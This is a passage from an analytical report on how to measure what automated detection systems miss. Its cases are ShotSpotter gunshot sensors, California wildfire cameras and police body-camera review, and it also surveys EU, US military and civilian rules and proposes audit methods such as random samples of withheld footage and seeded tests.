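These figures are more informative than a list of well-known failures, because the police learn of nearly every shooting in which someone is hit, whether or not a sensor detects it, but not of nearly every shooting in which nobody is hit. In Durham, 34% of the confirmed gunshot incidents had both an alert and a 911 call, 26% had only an alert and 40% had only a call. The sensors therefore detected 46% of the confirmed incidents that callers reported, which is also what the two-source formula gives for recall. Callers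 reported 57% of the confirmed incidents that the sensors detected.

SoundThinking disputes the Chicago findings. In December 2024 its lawyer said that the reporters had used "highly selective and misleading underlying data", and noted that the police had never found the company in breach of its contract, although the city would have gained financially from doing so. Much of the disagreement is about what to include in the total, and not only about the number of misses. South Side Weekly's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Failed to Detect Hundreds of Shootings* gave an earlier count that seemed to favour the company. It reported that police emailed the company about missed gunfire 575 times in 2023, which came to less than 10% of outdoor shootings. That percentage implies more than 5,750 outdoor shootings in about a year, whereas the later analysis counted just over 5,000 gun crimes in 20 months.

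One of the worst misses happened in December 2022, when somebody fired 55 rounds at a Chicago restaurant and wounded two men waiting for food. The men drove to a firehouse for help, and the gunshot sensors sent police no alert. Internal emails show that the company "had audio" of the shooting, but three nearby sensors were out of service and background noise was interfering with others. An executive wrote that he could not tell the city about the broken sensors or the shortage of staff to repair them. A colleague thought replacing the sensors would take at least a month. A city official demanded an explanation because the number of rounds made the case hard to ignore. If the sensors had missed two shots at an empty car instead, the miss might never have come to light.

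### When residents stop calling

Emergency calls are the main outside record for gunfire that hits nobody, and they can be unreliable too. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, and by August 2026 it had not announced a replacement. *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision* (Hecke, 2026) describes two shootings that month in areas the sensors used to cover. In one, nobody had called 911, but police officers happened to hear the shots and found a wounded man about five minutes later. In the other, the victim's call was cut off and he seems to have waited 17 minutes for help. The city has since changed its plan for testing gunshot detectors, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

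Such cases are the reverse of the 55-round miss and need the same caution. They prove that callers fail to report some shootings, but not that the sensors would have detected these two. In June 2023, 33 of New York's 122 confirmed alerts had no matching 911 call, which is better evidence that sensors detect shootings that callers don't report.

Sensors may also discourage people from calling 911. In Pittsburgh, 911 reports of gunfire fell by at least half after the city expanded ShotSpotter in 2018, and there were 780 in 2024. Confirmed gunshot injuries stayed at about 200 a year, according to the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). The University of Michigan (2026) argues that a drop in calls after sensors arrive reflects less reporting rather than less gunfire. Some of Pittsburgh's drop could also come from record-keeping, if dispatchers log a caller's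 report under an existing alert.

If residents call less often because they assume the microphones will detect gunfire, the sensors' apparent recall can rise even if the sensors haven't improved, because a shooting that the sensors don't detect and nobody reports is not counted as a miss. The City Controller treats the fall in calls as a reason to keep the sensors, but it is equally a reason to count their misses another way, such as by firing blanks at known places and times.

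In Fayetteville, North Carolina, 911 calls continued, but the police didn't record their outcomes. Officers had detailed instructions to log what they found after each ShotSpotter alert, including shell casings, victims and arrests, but no equivalent procedure for 911 calls. Gettleman and Kendall (2025) received no outcomes for incidents known only from a call, so in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* they could not assess the system's accuracy or compare it with callers' accuracy. This is an example of verification bias, which the city could have avoided by having officers fill in the same form after a call as after an alert.

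Researchers in Cleveland reached a more favourable conclusion after analysing 87,000 alerts, finding that ShotSpotter reliably identified when and where someone had fired a gun. According to Government Technology's *Report Finds ShotSpotter Results Mixed for Cleveland Police*, the police offered 53 examples of lives the system had saved. Callers also reported nearly all of those shootings, typically four minutes after the alert. A faster alert helps someone who is bleeding, but the 53 cases are poor evidence of recall because the police chose cases in which the system had worked.

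### Wildfires seen from mountaintops

The outside record is closer to complete for California's wildfire cameras, because firefighters eventually learn about almost every fire that grows. The ALERTCalifornia network has more than 1,200 cameras on peaks and towers. Each one turns a full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photographs per turn. Software looks for smoke and alerts dispatch centres, where people check the alerts before sending a crew.

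In 2024 there were 7,553 wildfires in the area that Cal Fire, California's fire service, protects. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that the cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22%. They detected 636 before anyone called 911, which is 38% of the fires they detected but only 8% of all fires.

Some of those early detections clearly mattered. In December 2024 the software flagged something unusual in a remote Orange County canyon at about two in the morning. Government Technology reports that this was the county fire authority's first AI alert about a vegetation fire that nobody had phoned in, and that crews kept the fire to under an acre. The following July, a camera alert at 2:33 a.m. led firefighters to a fire near Auburn, which they put out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square. At that hour, a neighbour might not have noticed either fire until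 it was much larger.

The other 5,885 fires don't all reflect software errors. Cameras can't see through mountains or into the bottom of a canyon, and people in cities report fires by phone almost as soon as they start. Crews may also have put out some fires before any smoke rose into view. The 22% figure is therefore the share of the state's fires that the whole network detected in time. The software's recall on smoke that a camera photographed could be far higher.

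The software's detection rate could also be lower than the detections suggest. The cameras picked up 1,032 fires only after someone had called 911. Dispatchers and fire officials can turn the cameras and zoom in, so after a call they may sometimes have pointed a camera at smoke that the software would not otherwise have found. Developers also had to train the software to ignore steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County. This spared dispatchers many false alarms, but the software might now classify smoke from a real fire beside the steam vents as steam.

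Cal Fire could distinguish between these explanations mostly with records it already has. For a random sample of the 5,885 fires, someone could look up the place and starting time, check which cameras had a clear line of sight, and open the photographs taken before the first call. If the photographs show smoke but the software sent no alert, the software missed the fire. The results would be useful beyond California, since agencies across the American West are adopting such cameras, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). This check would still leave out fires that burned out unseen, but those matter least to firefighters.

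### Recordings of the police

Nobody watches most police body-camera video, so what it shows seldom comes to light unless somebody complains. A supervisor who opens a few recordings is unlikely to pick the important one. In Los Angeles, a motorist's complaint exposed searches by police officers that the department's rules for reviewing video had not caught. People had selected the recordings for review, so the missed searches are not evidence against using software and, if anything, are a reason to try it.

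Some police departments now use programs that transcribe body camera audio and select recordings for supervisors, for instance because an officer swore or threatened someone. A program that relies on speech could easily miss an unlawful search in which everyone stays polite. It also can't flag an incident if the officer never switched the camera on.

As a simple first test of such a program, a department could find the recording behind each complaint that investigators upheld and count how many of those recordings the program had selected before the complaint arrived. The result would probably overstate how well the program works, because encounters with shouting and threats are the most likely both to trigger the software and to lead to a complaint. A driver who stood quietly while officers searched the boot may never have complained.

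## What law and inspectors can demand of a filter

Wounded students, emergency callers and fire crews have revealed events that filters missed, though they weren't trying to test the filters. Few laws require an agency to look for such misses itself. Most rules that apply to camera filters govern who checks flagged material, who may act on it and who is responsible for mistakes. An inspector who wants to know what a filter withheld usually has to rely on broader duties, such as those on accuracy or testing.

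### Whether a machine's look is surveillance

Arguably, a filter that scans a street does nothing to the people in it if nobody ever sees the footage. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, made this argument in 2005 about intelligence agencies that sift messages by computer. He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, so its sifting cannot invade privacy, and that the sifting keeps people from reading most messages. In 2018, the philosopher Kevin Macnish argued that people lose privacy only when somebody actually accesses information about them, although collecting it may wrong them in other ways. American law treats police dogs somewhat similarly. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because the sniff reveals only contraband.

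The argument is fairly persuasive for a filter that deletes a face within a second. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because the filter's output determines whom the police look at next. People who expect a camera to scan their faces may also stay away from a protest, whether or not an officer ever sees them.

European judges have mostly rejected Posner's view, while accepting that automated scanning intrudes less than human viewing. In *Bridges*, a Cardiff man challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list. If a face did not match, the system deleted its data almost immediately, without anyone seeing it. The High Court held in 2019 that this still interfered with the right to private life. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the cameras unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on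 the list and where to use them.

The Court of Appeal also found that the force had not done enough to learn whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force relied on what it knew about the people it had matched, and on the officers who checked each match before anyone acted. The judges found that human checks did not excuse the force from examining the software, and that figures for matched people were of little use without figures for everyone else the cameras had scanned. If 20 of 100 matched people are Black, that could be fair or badly skewed, depending on how many Black people walked past. Nobody could make this comparison because the system had deleted the data.

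*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) concerned emails and phone records, but the surveillance worked much like a camera filter. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency collects communications, software applies search terms to them, analysts examine what the software selected, and the agency keeps or shares the results. The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the interference grows from one stage to the next. Collecting a message and immediately discarding it is a fairly minor interference, but a country still needs safeguards throughout. The British system fell short because no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and search terms linked to particular people did not need prior approval.

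For a camera filter, the equivalent would be outside approval of the categories or written prompts that determine what reviewers see. But the judges were worried about software that selects too much, and their ruling does not require an agency to estimate what its search terms miss.

### What the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for such software, but the ones most relevant here do not apply yet. Rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as policing and border control, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. These dates include the 2026 amendments and come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

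The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes only gave Brussels more time. Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint, since the delay leaves what the duties require almost unchanged.

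The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a European army's filter for drone video. Police are not exempt, but the high-risk list covers only some uses. It includes *remote biometric identification* (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features) and software that border authorities use to detect people. It does not plainly mention detecting abandoned bags, crowds or falls, so much of the software France tried at the Olympics may fall outside the high-risk rules.

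| Duty on high-risk systems | What the Act requires | Could an inspector use it to examine withheld material? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system records events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the input behind each match | In part, but the minimum for biometric systems covers matches only |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The provider achieves an "appropriate" level and declares the measures used | Yes, if the provider has to declare recall |
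| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand, disregard and stop the system | Perhaps, on a strict reading |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | The user assigns competent people, monitors the system and keeps logs for at least six months | Logs, but not necessarily footage |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses performance data while the system is in use | Yes, if the monitoring plan includes misses |

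Article 14, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises this as being able to monitor, interpret and override the system, while being aware that people may rely on it too much. Reviewers can override an alert, but they cannot override the filter's decision to withhold a clip they never see. A strict inspector could still argue that the article requires reviewers to be able to detect a malfunctioning filter, that they cannot do so if they see only flagged material, and that the agency must therefore send them some withheld material as well. That is probably the best argument available under the article, but nobody can test it before the rules apply.

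Oversight is also meant to deal with what the Act's other duties leave unaddressed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping and accuracy among those duties. Recall therefore belongs first under accuracy, but the Act does not specify which measure to use, so a provider could declare a filter's precision and say little about what it misses.

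For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities as disproportionate. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, justifies the rule by the consequences of an incorrect match. The rule protects people from false alarms, but two checkers can't find a wanted person whom the software missed. They may also reject some correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree loses 19%.

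Other parts of the Act give inspectors stronger powers. Market regulators can obtain documentation and test data, and in some circumstances source code. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether a system has breached fundamental rights, the authorities that protect those rights can ask for technical tests. An inspector could use that power to test a filter by having actors walk past a camera. Providers must also report serious incidents. If a system misses an intruder who then kills somebody, that might count as a serious incident, but only if someone discovers that the camera had recorded him.

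### The Pentagon's directive and its testers

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who wrongly believed in 2021 that the policy required a person in every decision to fire. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase about judgment has never had a clear definition.

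The directive covers weapon systems, including those that cue targets to an operator. A separate program that selects drone video for intelligence analysts is not obviously a weapon system, so it may never go through the same review. The directive's standard also wouldn't help much with misses, because a commander can exercise careful judgment over a strike without knowing about a farmer the software failed to mark.

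On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Press coverage in mid-September still cited the 2023 version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a limited update of the directive's definitions.

The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national security AI, and defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. Missed targets and unmarked civilians are outcomes, so the new test methods could reasonably require a count of both. But the memorandum does not call for this count, and its main aim is faster adoption. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that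 the memorandum supports civil liberties in words only.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy for 2026 also emphasises adoption, calling for an "AI-first" force whose workflows are redesigned around what current AI can do. If a unit removes the people who used to search raw video, the filter's recall limits what the unit can find.

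In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that covered systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and that the Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records, like the tags Maven already attaches to its data, would contain little information about a vehicle the software never detected.

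The draft may not become law. POGO (2026), a watchdog group that follows military spending, reported in September that the House had passed its own version 216 to 212, while a Senate vote to take up the committee's bill had failed. Liang says the House text is less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), supported putting the directive's rule into law but thought oversight needed more detail to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

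Tests also need staff, and the Pentagon has cut the office that supervises testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025, though staffing was not the only reason for the drop. The cuts also ended all of a research institute's work for the office, according to CBS News.

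People disagree about how much the cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office matter. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a warning that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". A filter's low recall could easily be one of these. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking AI systems in realistic conditions, in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

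### Civilian agencies and people on trial

American civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. Senior officials can waive these practices.

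Testing and monitoring could cover a filter's misses, and the memorandum allows tests in which an agency gives a supplier's system new data and observes the output. However, the definition fits filters awkwardly because a clip that nobody sees does not seem to be the basis of any decision, even though its absence may affect one. The memorandum also does not govern the city and county police who use most of the American camera systems.

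Withheld footage might clear a person accused of a crime. American prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence that the police know about. It is less clear what they must disclose when footage is on a police server but no officer has opened it. No court appears to have settled this for video withheld by a filter, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of a face-recognition search, including information about the software's error rates.

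The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem with documents in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). Investigators had seized an enormous amount of data from a failed bank and used software to find the relevant files. The defendants wanted to search the rest. The court reasoned that prosecutors had not hidden the unselected data in the usual sense, since they did not know what was in it either. But it also thought the defence should have a chance to help define what counts as relevant. It found no violation, partly because the defendants had not identified what further searches might clarify or formally asked a court to order them.

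Applied to cameras, that reasoning would help a defendant who remembers wearing a grey jacket at nine o'clock and can name the street across town where they were. It would do little for someone who doesn't remember, or who doesn't know that a camera was there. The footage may also be deleted before the defendant can seek it. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates the constitutional right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith, and routine deletion would rarely count as bad faith.

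### Blame without control

Many of these rules rely on a person near the end of the process. Madeleine Clare Elish criticized this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

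Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to make the corrections the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. Before agencies deploy an algorithm, Green would have them show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that lawmakers often require a person without deciding what the person is for. Correcting errors, slowing a process down and taking responsibility are different jobs, and someone equipped for one may be useless at another.

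These criticisms apply even more strongly to a filter that withholds images. Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who could see the case and still failed to correct the algorithm. A reviewer who never receives a clip can't correct the filter's mistake in withholding it, even with perfect judgment and unlimited time. The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* similarly argues that what an AI system selects and ranks partly determines a commander's decision, even when the commander keeps the authority to make it.

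Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised the same concern on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI held by Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Oliverio reports that she argued the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. An auditor can ask those questions about a tank the software missed in snow, so they suit a filter better than a rule about approval does.

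Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports military leaders' reply that AI supports their decisions and does not control them. This is a fair answer to the fear that software will fire on its own, but a weaker one to Mysyshyn, because a commander can fully control the choice among three targets without knowing that there was a fourth, or that one of the three is a school.

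Human checks do stop false alarms, and the supplier's reviewers in Queensland rejected about 19 in 20 of the cases they saw. Making a named person responsible can also give that person a reason to demand better evidence about the software before relying on it. Critics of human review are not asking for the reviewer's removal. Their work implies that a law should give reviewers the job of judging flagged material and make somebody else answerable for recall, usually whoever buys the filter and sets its threshold. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar argument about military systems. It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and calls for suppliers to disclose known failure modes before they win a contract.

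Just Security, a website on national security law, lists over-reliance on AI among the dangers to civilians and notes that many approaches to military AI assume human control is a safeguard. That assumption is most reliable when the reviewer can see the mistake.

### Five demands and what they would cost

The most useful thing an inspector can demand is a random sample of the withheld material, set aside before the system deletes it. Inspectors do not need access to everything a camera records. If Queensland kept one withheld assessment in a thousand, it would have about 206,000 to check for 2024. At ten seconds each, that would take about 570 hours, or 14 weeks' work for one person. The main limitation is that a random sample may miss rare events. Phone use at the wheel is common enough for a sample to be informative, but a sample of station video may not contain a single weapon.

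Independent seeded tests are better for rare events. After *Bridges*, two British police forces had the National Physical Laboratory test their face-recognition software. Volunteers whose photographs were on a watch list walked past the cameras, and at one setting the software recognised 89% of them, according to the laboratory's 2023 report. The figure is too old to describe current software, but the test shows that police can measure recall on a real street. The inspector should choose the events and the day, not the supplier. Staging a weapon is dangerous because an alert could bring armed officers, so the police would have to know about the test even if the reviewers did not.

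Records of threshold changes take almost no effort to keep. Each entry needs the date, the old and new values, the reason and the person who approved it. The record should also cover changes to zones, image size, prompt wording and model version, since any of these can alter what gets through. If the system also keeps the score of every item, without the picture, an inspector can count how many clips each change moved from flagged to withheld, though not how many of those clips were relevant. This count would have been useful in Cannes, where the city raised its threshold after the film festival.

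Agencies have more reason to resist publishing estimates of their misses, because a burglar could exploit the knowledge that a detector often misses people who crouch. An agency could publish overall recall, with the sample size and margin of error, and give the breakdown by type of event to the inspector in confidence. The formula must also be fixed in advance and must not count false alarms as successes, or a supplier could improve its score the way New York's gunshot contract allows. Even a figure calculated this way can mislead people who compare cities, because one city's events may be easier to detect than another's.

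The right to open the raw feed mostly helps reviewers see a flagged clip in context. An analyst who receives a clip of a vehicle could look at where the vehicle came from, and a camera operator could check whether a person on the tracks has a colleague nearby. The right is a poor way to find what the filter missed. SNCF's reviewers could open any of 11,000 cameras but had no time to watch more than a few. The right also lets reviewers watch people whom nobody suspects of anything, so an agency should log each use and might limit access to the minutes and cameras around a flagged clip. Reviewers can't use the right at all if an aircraft or satellite never sends the feed down.

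An agency that can adopt only two of the five measures should choose the random share and the seeded tests, because only those two can be used to estimate recall. It can also add the threshold log, which takes few resources.

### Deleting quickly and checking later

European data protection law requires agencies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. For a camera filter, that seems to favour deleting withheld images at once. Almost everyone in them is innocent, and a store of their movements would tempt police with other investigations, lawyers in divorce cases and thieves. Once the images are deleted, the agency can't misuse or lose them.

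Retention also protects people, though often not the same people that deletion protects. Retained images can show that a filter misses pedestrians in wheelchairs, flags one ethnic group more often than another, or withheld the clip that would have cleared a defendant. South Wales Police had a good reason to delete unmatched faces, but could not answer a question about bias as a result. Deletion also suits an agency or supplier that would prefer not to know its filter's miss rate.

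On Posner's view of privacy, the audit is worse than the filter, because it shows a human reviewer people whom only a machine would otherwise have seen. Even readers who don't fully accept that view can agree that sampling takes away some privacy. Suppose a commuter passes a Queensland camera 460 times a year, and each pass produces one assessment. If the state keeps one in a thousand assessments for the sample, the commuter has about a 37% chance of appearing in it at least once that year.

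The drawback seems acceptable if the sample is small, sealed and short-lived. A device that the filter cannot influence would pick items at random as they arrive. The system would encrypt them with a key held by the inspector, so the police could not browse them. Trained readers would record whether each item was relevant, and the system would then destroy the pictures and keep only the counts. The system could also blur faces when testing phone detection, but not when testing face recognition, because blurring would ruin the test.

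Sampling would require keeping fewer images than it might seem. A system with Queensland's volume that deleted withheld images after an hour, as New South Wales does, would hold about 23,500 of them at any time. A sealed sample of one in a thousand, kept for 30 days, would add about 17,000. In *Bridges*, where the cameras had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, the same rate would have preserved about 500, enough to estimate the share of women, or of any ethnic group, among the people scanned to within about four or five percentage points. The sample would not have measured how often the system missed people on a watch list, because hardly anyone in a random 500 would be on one, so the force would still have needed volunteers.

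EU law has a model for this kind of exception. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data will not do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A legislature could write a similar rule for counting what a filter misses, which would be better than leaving each agency to guess whether a sample is lawful.

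It is hard to decide what a reader should do if the sample shows a man beating a woman in a car park. Requiring readers to report every offence would make the sample another way of watching people, but if they can report nothing, someone they could have helped may be hurt. A reasonable rule would let readers report only a serious danger to life, and let a judge unseal a picture that might clear a defendant. Each exception weakens the seal slightly, so lawmakers should fix the exceptions before the first sample is drawn, when nobody knows whose picture will be in it.
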